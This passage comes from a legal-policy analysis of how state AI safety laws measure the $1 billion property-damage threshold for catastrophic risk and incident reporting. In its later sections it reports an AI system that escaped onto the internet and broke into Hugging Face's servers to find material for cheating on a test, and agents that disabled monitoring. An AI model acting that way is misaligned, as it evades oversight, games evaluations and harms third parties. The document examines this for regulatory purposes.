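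A loss to one company can also be a gain to another. If ships divert to neighboring ports, those ports might earn an extra $180 million. Subtracting that from the $1.15 billion leaves $970 million, which is below the threshold. If the threshold is meant to identify catastrophes, it is odd to count business that merely moved to other ports as though it had been destroyed. A supporter of the broad reading could object that nobody subtracts a thief's gain from the value of what was stolen. But the neighboring ports, unlike a thief, would have a right to the money because they earned it by unloading ships.

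The middle reading has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the $220 million in fees that the closed port lost may include the $180 million that its rivals gained. Supporters of this reading can answer that they are measuring the owner's loss, not the economy's. The $80 million spent on restoring the software doesn't have this problem, because the neighboring ports' extra business doesn't offset that cost.

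## Would large cyber incidents pass $1 billion on each reading?

Several cyber incidents of the past decade have cost more than $1 billion, but lost income often makes up much of the total. So the same incident can easily pass the property threshold on one reading and fall far short of it on another.

### An invented attack, item by item

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a group of manufacturers. It ruins some of their machines, encrypts their design files and demands a ransom, which a few of them pay. Their factories stop for several weeks, and so do many of the businesses that buy from them.

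| Loss, in millions of dollars | Amount | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware replaced | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Data recreated | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Ransom | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Victims' lost income | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Response costs, such as lawyers and letters to customers | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Customers' lost income | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
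| Fall in share values | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,850** | **330** | **1,350** | **2,850** |

The narrow total is the cost of replacing what the agent ruined, plus the ransom, which is money the manufacturers already had. This total would have to triple to pass $1 billion, and only the data loss could plausibly grow that much. If nobody could recreate the design files, and they were worth more than $910 million to their owners, the losses would pass $1 billion even on the narrow reading.

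On the middle reading, the total passes $1 billion only because it includes the victims' lost income. Without that income, it would be $450 million. The total also includes response costs, assuming they follow from the harm to the machines and files. A court could exclude all of these costs, and the total would still be $1.23 billion.

The customers' lost income is the largest item that counts on the broad reading, but it doesn't change the result, because the manufacturers' own losses already exceed $1 billion. It would matter if the factories had reopened sooner and the manufacturers had lost $400 million in income instead of $900 million. The total would then be $850 million on the middle reading and $2.35 billion on the broad reading.

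The fall in share values is larger than all the other losses combined, but both laws exclude it. Including it would also count some losses twice, since share prices fall partly because investors expect a company to lose income.

### Change Healthcare

Real incidents rarely come with such a clear list. The ones below test only the property threshold. None would have met the other conditions in the AI laws, because human hackers carried out the attacks and the CrowdStrike outage was a mistake.

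The most detailed figures are for the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that carries medical claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group (2025) put the attack's 2024 cost at $3.09 billion, made up of $867 million in reduced revenue and $2.223 billion in "direct response costs".

Those response costs include investigating the attack and repairing its effects, as well as helping doctors and hospitals. Optum Insight, the division that runs Change Healthcare, bore $1.296 billion of them. Two other divisions bore $654 million, mostly extra medical costs from accommodations for care providers. The parent company bore the remaining $273 million, for costs such as interest expense.

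Only the Optum Insight portion is likely to include much spending on repairs. The attack would pass $1 billion on the narrow reading if more than about 77 percent of that portion went toward restoring systems and data, but the company did not break that spending down further.

Optum Insight's losses pass $1 billion more clearly on the middle reading. Its response costs and lost revenue add up to $2.163 billion. Lost revenue overstates lost income, but the total would still be about $1.7 billion if saved costs offset half of the lost revenue.

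The broad total would be higher than $3.09 billion, because UnitedHealth's figure leaves out what the attack cost everyone else. The company's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told a Senate committee that the attack caused "incredible disruption" across the health care system, and mentioned pharmacists who had to submit claims by hand. UnitedHealth also had further costs from the attack in 2025, but it included them in a $2.8 billion charge that also covers business exits, restructuring and layoffs, so the attack's share is unclear.

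### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computer systems, and its factories stopped for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that rates large cyber incidents in the UK, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The £1.9 billion estimate is about $2.5 billion at $1.33 to the pound, roughly the rate at the time.

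The Centre's method is close to the broad reading. It includes business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain interruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

Very little of the total would count on the narrow reading. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* reports that the Centre estimated recovery and rebuilding costs at £50 million to £150 million, or about $67 million to $200 million. The Centre left out any ransom or data-breach costs because it had no public evidence that they were significant.

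The middle total is harder to work out. The Centre assumed that JLR's production stopped for about five weeks and that each week cost £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit. Fixed costs are expenses such as rent that a company pays whether or not it makes anything.

Five weeks at that rate come to £540 million. Recovery costs bring the total to between £590 million and £690 million, or at most about $920 million, which is below the threshold. But JLR itself bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, and half is about $1.26 billion. The difference is presumably mostly income JLR lost while it restarted production in phases, a process the Centre expected to continue into early 2026. JLR's own losses therefore pass the threshold only if losses from the slow restart count as well as those from the shutdown.

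Even that may not be enough on the middle reading, which requires the lost income to follow from harm to property. When the Centre made its estimate, JLR had not publicly explained what kind of attack it had suffered. If JLR disconnected systems that the intruders hadn't reached, much of its lost income might not count.

The rest of the £1.9 billion fell on more than 5,000 other organizations, including suppliers and dealers, and on local businesses. The Centre described the attack as aimed at JLR alone, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). These losses would therefore generally count only on the broad reading.

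### The CrowdStrike outage

The main estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is in *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, a company that monitors online services and sells insurance against their failure. Parametrix puts the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It used a model rather than the companies' bills, and it left out losses to businesses that depend on those companies.

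Parametrix divided the loss by industry, not by type. Its press release from five days after the outage, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), lists losses of $1.938 billion for health care, $1.149 billion for banking and about $860 million for six airlines. Delta later put its own loss at about $500 million. If both figures were right, the other five airlines would have lost only about $360 million together, so either Parametrix's airline estimate was too low or Delta's was too high.

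The estimate is a reasonable guide to the middle reading because it leaves out ripple effects, but only if crashing a computer counts as harming it. On the narrow reading, the total would be the cost of getting the computers working again. The update crashed more than 8 million of them worldwide, so an average repair cost of $125 would be enough to reach $1 billion. That might pay for an hour or two of a technician's time, though some machines probably needed less.

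### NotPetya and the attacks of 2026

The 2017 NotPetya attack reportedly did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. It would pass $1 billion on the narrow reading if about a tenth of that went toward replacing or restoring machines and data. A tenth seems plausible because NotPetya destroyed files on a very large scale, but the reported total has no breakdown to confirm it.

Merck's loss of more than $1.4 billion probably would not pass on the narrow reading. The malware infected more than 40,000 of its machines, so the total would reach $1 billion only if restoring each machine and its data cost about $25,000. Mondelez's entire claim, including its unfilled orders, came to about $4,000 for each server and laptop it lost. Merck's systems also ran drug production, so they may have cost more to restore, but probably not six times as much. On the middle reading, Merck's own figure would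 pass because lost income counts.

Two attacks on American medical-device makers in 2026 may also have been very expensive. In March, a group calling itself Handala said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and devices at Stryker, according to TechRadar's *US medtech giant Stryker suffers outage after apparent Iranian cyberattack*. If that number is right, restoring them would reach $1 billion only at an average cost of about $5,000 each. That seems unlikely, since a remotely wiped phone or laptop usually still works.

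Stryker's first-quarter revenue was $6.02 billion, $340 million less than analysts had expected, according to MarketBeat's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Releases Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.38 EPS*. The shortfall is only a rough guide to the attack's effect, because forecasts can be wrong for other reasons, but it is well below the $1 billion threshold.

The other attack disrupted Boston Scientific's manufacturing and shipping on August 25, according to Insider Monkey's *Boston Scientific (BSX) Didn’t Miss on Demand or Devices* (2026). KSL's *Boston Scientific says cyberattack likely to hurt 2026 sales, profit* reports that the company expected a "material" effect on its third-quarter and full-year results. In financial reporting, an effect is material if it would matter to investors, and it can be far smaller than $1 billion.

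The table below adds the Bybit theft of 2025, because it is the clearest case of a cyberattack that passes on the narrow reading.

| Incident | Total and where it comes from | Split by type of loss | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, worldwide (2017) | More than $10 billion, as reported | None available | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| NotPetya, Merck alone | More than $1.4 billion, from Merck's lawsuit | None in the appellate opinion | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
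| Change Healthcare (2024) | $3.09 billion for 2024, from UnitedHealth Group's accounts | $2.223 billion in response costs, $867 million in lost revenue | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage (2024) | $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's model of large US companies | By industry only | Possibly | Yes, if a crash harms a computer | Yes |
| Bybit theft (2025) | About $1.5 billion, the value of the stolen cryptocurrency | All stolen property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
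| Jaguar Land Rover (2025) | About $2.5 billion, from the Cyber Monitoring Centre's model of UK losses | $67–200 million for recovery, nearly all the rest lost income | No | Depends on why systems stopped and whether the slow restart counts | Yes |
| Stryker (2026) | No overall total; revenue was $340 million below forecasts | Not available | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

### One incident or many?

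Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the large companies it disrupted an average of $44 million each. The outage passes $1 billion only if these losses are added together, which the AI laws allow only if they arise from "a single incident".

Grouping the losses seems natural in that case, because one company sent out one faulty update on one day. NotPetya was a single outbreak that began with one accounting program, so its victims' losses probably belong in one total too.

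The best-known dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies led by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center that summer and arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance for each "occurrence". Hijackers flew a plane into each tower, less than 20 minutes apart. Silverstein argued that these were two occurrences, which would have doubled the maximum payment, and the insurers argued that they were one.

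Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts first had to decide which wording each had accepted. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or one series of similar causes. In 2003, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the attacks were a single occurrence under that definition. Another form did not define the word, and the court held that a jury could reasonably find one occurrence or two. In 2004, one jury found that most of the insurers before it had accepted the form with the definition. That same year, a second jury found two occurrences for a group of insurers that had not accepted that form.

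The AI laws resemble the form that did not define "occurrence." Careful people disagreed about how many occurrences there were in an exceptionally well-documented attack, so they could certainly disagree about how many there are when an agent spreads through hundreds of networks.

Silverstein wanted more occurrences because each one gave him another $3.5 billion of cover. Under the AI laws, a developer that hoped to avoid reporting would also want more occurrences, but to make each incident's total smaller. The state would argue, as the insurers did, that everything was one event.

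Suppose an agent breaks into 200 companies on a Friday through a flaw in their payroll software and causes $700 million in property damage. The software's maker fixes the flaw by Monday, but on Thursday the agent uses a flaw in a different program to cause another $500 million in damage at 150 other companies. If an incident means one method of attack, these are two incidents, and neither passes $1 billion. If it means one continuous operation by the same agent, they are a single incident totaling $1.2 billion.

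The drafting history helps the developer. The two attacks would easily have fit within one "scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature removed those words from SB 53, which suggests that a common plan is not enough to make separate attacks a single incident.

The state has a better argument under the remaining text about victims than about methods. Both laws refer to a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so they identify the incident by what the model does. That wording doesn't make each victim a separate incident. An agent that breaks into 200 companies' networks through one flaw in one weekend has probably caused one incident. If two strangers each use the same model to attack different targets, they have probably caused two incidents, because the attacks have only the model in common.

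The Cyber Monitoring Centre has grouped attacks more loosely. It treated the April 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event costing £270 million to £440 million, partly because one hacking group claimed both (CIR Magazine, *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*). But the Centre aims to measure damage to an economy, and no company faces a penalty if the Centre wrongly groups two attacks.

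### Counting the same money twice

When an insurer pays a claim, it takes over part of the victim's loss without creating a new one. If an attack costs a company $700 million and its insurer pays $400 million, the loss is still $700 million, whoever bears it. Adding the insurer's payment would wrongly raise the total to $1.1 billion, above the threshold, and subtracting it would wrongly lower the total to $300 million.

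Published estimates often give both the total loss and the insured portion, which makes it easy to count the same loss twice. Parametrix expected insurers to cover between $540 million and $1.08 billion of the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike loss, and Gorelick (2024) likewise reports that most of the damage would go uninsured. Reinsurance can lead to further double counting. An insurer that pays a victim $400 million may recover half of it from a reinsurer, and the victim, the insurer and the reinsurer will then all record a loss from the same attack.

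Counting emergency loans as losses can also inflate the total. UnitedHealth lent care providers $9.03 billion after the Change Healthcare attack stopped their payments, and had received $4.51 billion back by the end of 2024. Adding the loans to its $3.09 billion would roughly quadruple the total, but a repaid loan is not a loss. If a clinic never repays, that may be because it lost income during the outage, and a broad total would already include that lost income.

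Estimates of different scope can also overlap. Merck's $1.4 billion is presumably part of the $10 billion for NotPetya. Adding individual victims' losses from press reports to a figure for the whole industry will count the largest victims twice.

### Sales that come back later

A business that stops for two weeks may later recover much of its lost sales. Stryker had its factories fully running again by the start of April 2026 and expected to recover most of its lost first-quarter sales over the rest of the year. Hospitals that needed its equipment in March still needed it in May. A hotel would recover less because it can't sell a room for a night that has already passed.

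A company's lasting loss is the income it never recovers plus what it spends on overtime and faster shipping to catch up. Excluding recovered income can change the result on the middle reading. If the manufacturers in the invented attack later recover 40 percent of their $900 million in lost income, the middle total falls from $1.35 billion to $990 million, just below the threshold.

Nobody knows how much of the lost income will be recovered until months later, but a developer has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law specifies whether to count the income as lost when the factory stops or to subtract the sales it can expect to make up later. Insurers commonly settle the amount afterward, which a developer with a reporting deadline can't do.

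### Losses in other states and countries

Neither definition limits where the deaths or property losses can happen. A developer might still argue that California's legislature was concerned with harm in California, since courts often presume that a state law applies only within the state.

That presumption fits poorly here. Both laws regulate what a developer publishes and reports, and a victim's location doesn't change where the developer does those things. The same sentence also covers deaths, so if losses outside California didn't count, deaths outside it wouldn't either. A model that helped kill 60 people in Nevada would then not have caused a catastrophe under California law, and it is hard to believe the legislature meant that.

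If losses everywhere count, national estimates are too low. The £1.9 billion estimate for JLR covers only the UK, although the attack stopped the company's production worldwide. A developer assessing a similar attack would have to add losses at foreign factories and dealers and convert the total into dollars. In a close case, the exchange rate could determine whether the total passes $1 billion, and neither law specifies which date's rate to use.

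### Doing the sums before anything happens

Even after an incident, a good estimate takes time. According to Computer Weekly, the Cyber Monitoring Centre had four to six people working full time on the JLR attack for more than a month, in a team led by two actuaries. Their estimate still had a range of £500 million. Most developers will make their estimates before any harm occurs, when they assess whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of a billion-dollar loss. They will have no victims to ask, and will have to construct a hypothetical incident as well as estimate its cost.

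Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can break into a remote-management program that 5,000 companies use. They estimate that an escaped agent would reach 2,000 of those companies before anyone stopped it. The average victim would spend $350,000 restoring its data and machines and lose $500,000 in income, and its customers would lose another $700,000.

| | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
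|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per company attacked | $350,000 | $850,000 | $1.55 million |
| Total for 2,000 companies | $700 million | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Companies needed to pass $1 billion | About 2,860 | About 1,180 | About 650 |

The last row is probably the most useful to the developer, because the number of victims is the estimate it should trust least. On the narrow reading, whether the damage passes $1 billion depends on whether defenders would stop the agent at 2,000 companies or at 3,000, which nobody can know. On the broad reading, it passes $1 billion unless they stop the agent very early.

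The $1 billion threshold applies to the size of the harm if it happened, without discounting for how unlikely it is. Suppose the developer puts the chance of such an attack at one in 500. The amount to compare with the threshold is still the middle total of $1.7 billion, rather than the expected loss of $3.4 million. The probability matters only to whether the risk is foreseeable and material. Neither law gives a probability at which a risk becomes material, so a developer could reasonably decide that one in 500 is too small or that it is far too large to ignore.

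A developer can estimate some of the missing numbers from past incidents, but the estimates again depend on the reading. Wells (2025) reports in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* that the Centre attributed "virtually all" of the JLR loss to operational disruption and expected future high-impact incidents to come more often from disruption than from stolen data. On the narrow reading, a developer that used JLR as its model victim would count $67 million to $200 million per victim, and one incident would need between 5 and 15 such victims to reach the threshold. On the middle reading, one victim would be enough if all of JLR's lost income followed from harm to its systems.

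## Who can settle the meaning, and what must developers report meanwhile?

Judges, regulators and legislators could each decide which losses count when a developer estimates how much damage its model could do, but none appears to have done so. Developers can't wait for an answer, because California's reporting duty is already in force and New York's will take effect soon.

### Why a court ruling may take years

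The most direct way to get a ruling is a penalty case, which only the state's attorney general can bring, and only against a large developer. Suppose California's Attorney General sues a developer for not reporting an attack that cost its victims $1.6 billion. If the developer argues that only $300 million of that was property damage, the judge would have to decide which losses count.

But only incidents within a certain range of losses raise the question. If an agent permanently erased $3 billion worth of data, the loss would pass the threshold on any reading, while total losses of $50 million across all victims would be too small however "property" is read. Even a suitable case might settle, as *Merck* and *Mondelez* did. California can recover at most $1 million for one unreported incident, which is probably less than a developer would spend on lawyers to contest the meaning of "property"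 through an appeal.

An employee might get to court first, because SB 53 lets covered employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer broke the law, so a judge could find her reading of "property" reasonable without deciding whether it was right.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may not produce an answer either. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so he could in principle use it to argue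 that OpenAI broke SB 53. But Lecher, CBS News and the Associated Press don't mention an SB 53 claim in their coverage of the suit, and a public nuisance claim doesn't require the state to prove a billion dollars in property damage.

### What the regulators can decide

New York has given a regulator more power to settle the question than California has. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". A rule could specify that property damage includes the owner's lost income during an outage. The department also supervises insurance companies, so it should know the difference between repair costs and business interruption.

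*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, mentions this rulemaking power but no rule made under it, and the office does not appear to have adopted one since. The office's authority does not take effect until January, with the rest of the Act. Courts would give some weight to a rule on property damage but could reject one that went beyond the statute. A rule that counted every financial loss would be easier to challenge than one that chose between repair costs and the owner's lost income.

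A New York rule would not bind California, but it could influence how people read SB 53 because, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that had to follow the rule in New York might find it simpler to use the same method in both states.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a narrower role. It runs the incident reporting system and reviews the reports, but the only regulations SB 53 expressly lets it adopt are ones designating federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. It could explain informally how it reads "property", but a court would not have to agree. Its public page for developers, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to the reporting portal and refers readers to the bill, but doesn't explain which losses count.

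Both states' reporting systems must collect the reasons an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer reporting a large financial loss would therefore have to explain, at least roughly, why it thinks the loss is property damage. Over time, regulators could learn how developers interpret the term, but outsiders might not, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests.

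California's Department of Technology must also review some of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply, but not "property" or "catastrophic risk". New York's office has a broader role, because its annual reports, starting in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the Act.

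Congress could make the question irrelevant by overriding the state laws with a federal one. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. OpenAI still cited the lack of a federal framework when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, according to Engadget.

### Deadlines that depend on the total

Both states' reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, not when the attack happens. California allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an attack qualifies only because of its cost, the developer may discover the attack long before it discovers that a critical safety incident has occurred.

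Suppose an unsupervised AI agent wipes the scheduling software of several railroads. The developer follows the losses as the railroads and their customers announce them.

| Days after the attack | Narrow total so far | Middle total so far | Broad total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| 14 | $150 million | $650 million | $1.35 billion |
| 45 | $250 million | $1.15 billion | $2.65 billion |

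If the developer learns on the days shown that the total has passed $1 billion, the broad reading requires a report to New York by day 17 and to California by day 29. On the middle reading, the deadlines are day 48 and day 60. On the narrow reading, the developer never has to report.

A California official might object that the developer discovered the incident when it learned of the attack, and so had to report by about day 15. Counting from that day would prevent a developer from delaying its report by being slow to add up the losses. But on the middle reading, the railroads have lost well under $1 billion by day 15, so there isn't yet a critical safety incident to discover.

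New York's "reasonable belief" test is harder to postpone, because the developer doesn't need an exact total. If the developer knows that the agent erased unique data at 3,000 companies and that such data is usually worth at least $500,000 to each, then even before any bills arrive it has good reason to believe the loss exceeds $1 billion.

Erased data is gone on the first day, even if nobody knows what it was worth, but a railroad loses income gradually during a shutdown. On day 3, the developer might confidently expect the shutdown to cost $1.15 billion in the end. The New York test depends on whether the developer believes that an incident "has occurred", and most of that loss hasn't occurred yet.

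Both laws let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, which makes it easier to report early with a rough estimate. Both also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but not for reporting fast-growing financial losses.

### Does the harm itself have to exceed $1 billion?

The deadlines above assume that an attack becomes reportable only when the actual loss passes $1 billion. There is some doubt about that, because one kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and neither law defines "materialization".

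Suppose engineers warn a town that its dam could fail and cause $1 billion in damage. The dam then fails while the reservoir is half empty, causing only $200 million in damage. Many people would say the risk the engineers warned about had materialized. Others would say the risk was of a billion-dollar flood, which never happened.

An AI attack could raise the same question. Suppose a developer predicts that its model could cause $3 billion in property damage by breaking into a widely used program. An escaped agent then breaks into that program, but defenders stop it after $200 million in damage. The developer has nothing to report under this category if the harm itself must exceed $1 billion, but it must report if the predicted kind of attack only has to happen and do some harm.

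The purpose of the reporting rules favors the second interpretation. Both legislatures wanted incident reports to alert the authorities to emerging risks, and a state would likely learn of a billion-dollar disaster without a confidential report. The other categories also cover incidents that are not catastrophes. For example, a developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that injures one person.

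The text better supports the first interpretation. A risk is catastrophic partly because of the size of the possible harm, so it is natural to say that the risk has materialized only when harm of that size occurs. The second interpretation also has no minimum, so an attack of the predicted kind that did $10,000 of damage would qualify.

The drafting history supports the same reading. The legislature removed property damage from the loss-of-control category when it revised SB 53. But the definition of catastrophic risk also covers evading a developer's control, so if any harm from a materialized risk were reportable, many of the cases the legislature removed would become reportable again.

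An incident probably has to cause more than $1 billion in harm, or injure or kill more than 50 people, to be reportable. If a court decided that less harm was enough, the meaning of "property" would matter less after an attack, because the reporting category refers only to "harm". An attack that cost its victims $200 million in lost income could then be reportable even on the narrow reading of property. That reading would still affect whether the developer had faced a catastrophic risk at all.

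### How developers' own frameworks measure harm

A large developer has to decide which losses to consider in its published framework before any attack. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds. These describe what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer adds protections against model theft and misuse.

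This approach is practical because a developer can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network without estimating lost sales. But the AI laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. A developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", and it can't decide that for a cyberattack without some view of which losses count.

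A developer may also have its own definition of severe harm, which can cause confusion if it counts different losses from the statutes. Suppose a framework aims to prevent more than $50 billion in "economic damage". That phrase ordinarily includes lost income, so it covers more kinds of loss than "damage to, or loss of, property" does on the narrow or middle reading. But its dollar threshold is 50 times the statutory one.

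If an agent erased $2 billion worth of data and cost businesses another $20 billion in lost trade, the attack would exceed the statutory threshold on every reading but fall well below the framework's figure. An attack that caused $60 billion in lost trade but only $100 million in restoration costs would exceed the framework's figure but fall below the statutory threshold on the narrow reading. The developer therefore can't assume that meeting its own standard satisfies the law, or that the law covers everything in that standard. Both laws allow "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a framework could use the statutory figure for one tier and a higher figure for another.

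New York's wording may give the state slightly more reason than California has to demand that a developer's framework explain which losses it counts. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

The Hugging Face attack easily meets most of the definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the system found ways onto the internet without human direction while looking for secret information that would help it cheat on a test. The system therefore carried out a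 cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and also evaded its developer's control.

The incident appears to fall outside the category for materialized risks because the harm was too small. Neither company appears to have published a total for the losses. On the narrow reading, the total would include the cost of repairing any systems the agents altered. If they copied test answers and nobody published them, the copying would add little or nothing. The middle reading would add any income Hugging Face lost because of damage to its systems, and the broad reading would add every investigator's bill. Nothing either company has disclosed suggests that these costs come close to $1 billion.

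The result could change if a court decided that the harm from a materialized risk can be smaller. According to Lecher, Bonta has called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the state could argue from that that a known risk had materialized. It would still have to show that the foreseeable risk was of more than $1 billion in property damage or of mass casualties, not just of a break-in like this one.

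A later disclosure also raises the question of deception. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The exclusion for tests designed to draw out deception would not cover agents doing ordinary internal work, so one of the doubts about the Hugging Face attack would not apply here. The state would still have to prove the other elements, including the increased catastrophic risk.

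The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. None appears to be public. Cal OES must publish annual reports starting January 1, 2027, but only with anonymized and aggregated information, so readers might learn how many incidents it reviewed but not which companies were involved.

The Attorney General has had to get information in other ways. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced in late September that he had subpoenaed OpenAI in his investigation of the company. According to CBS News, he later described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents and complained that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of the others. The property threshold does little to help the state get that information, because it applies to each incident separately. Eighty attacks that each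 did $20 million in property damage would total $1.6 billion, and none would be reportable on that ground.

### Reporting while the meaning is unsettled

The cautious choice after an attack is to report whenever the total exceeds $1 billion on the broad reading. This would produce few reports, because few cyberattacks have ever cost that much even on that reading, and the AI laws cover only those in which a model acted without supervision or escaped control. Most of these attacks would already be widely known, so the reports would mainly add technical details that the state could use.

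A developer might still hesitate to report, because both states can pass reports to other government bodies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Describing $1.2 billion in lost income as property damage could also hurt the developer if victims later sued. It could reduce that risk by stating that it is reporting in case lost income counts, without conceding that it does.

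The penalty for failing to report an incident that should have been reported is small for these companies. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million. Underreporting would mostly harm other people, because a state that doesn't know how an agent got into one group of companies can't warn the next group. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

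The broad reading takes much more work to apply in a framework. A developer would have to consider every scenario in which a model could disrupt trade, including those in which it damages nothing, and estimate losses for companies several steps away from the attack. The state could also enforce what the framework promises, so a developer that promised to count suppliers' losses and then ignored them could owe a penalty even if a court later decided that the statute never required it to count them.

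This gives developers a reason to be vague, but vagueness has risks too. If a developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic cyber risk without disclosing that it left out all lost income, readers who assume that lost income counts could be badly misled. Both laws excuse a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that states openly "we count restoration costs and stolen funds, but not lost income" is in a much better position to rely on that defense. The defense covers only statements, not a failure to report an incident.

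A sensible compromise would be for the developer to state one reading of "property damage" in its framework, show how its assessment would change under the others, and report an actual attack if it meets the threshold under any of them. This would take some extra analysis, but it would let regulators see which risks count as catastrophic only under some readings.

### How legislators could fix the wording

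Legislators have responded to the Hugging Face attack without redefining property damage. According to KTVU, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies in September 2026 to agree on a pace for development that third parties could verify, and said this should not replace government action. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the stricter SB 1047. The penalties in that bill also depended partly on "damage to property", so reviving it would not necessarily settle which losses count.

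A short amendment could. The table gives some possible wordings, each with a different disadvantage.

| Possible amendment | Effect | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Measure damage or loss by the cost of restoring the property or, if nobody can restore it, by its value | Adopts the narrow reading | Leaves out most of the cost of a long shutdown |
| Add income that owners lose while they can't use their property, even if it is undamaged | Adopts the middle reading and counts outages | Developers must estimate other companies' income |
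| Replace "damage to, or loss of, property" with "economic loss to any person" | Adopts the broad reading | Has no clear stopping point and invites double counting |
| Require a report whenever a model breaks into another company's systems without authorization | Makes the size of the loss irrelevant to reporting | Produces many reports of minor break-ins |

The second amendment would remove the most uncertainty for its length, since lost income is the largest disputed item in many attacks. Legislators would need to decide whether it covers income lost when a company disconnects healthy systems as a precaution. If it doesn't, a developer could argue that much of the income lost in a shutdown like Jaguar Land Rover's didn't count.

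The last amendment, which resembles OpenAI's proposal, would not help a developer decide which risks to include in its framework, because that still depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

Legislators could therefore keep the $1 billion figure for deciding which risks a developer must plan for, but set a lower figure, or none, for reporting attacks that have happened. That would also settle the dispute over "materialization". If only one state made these changes, though, developers would have to apply different tests to the same attack, and a court in another state might treat the amendment as evidence that the old wording meant something else.
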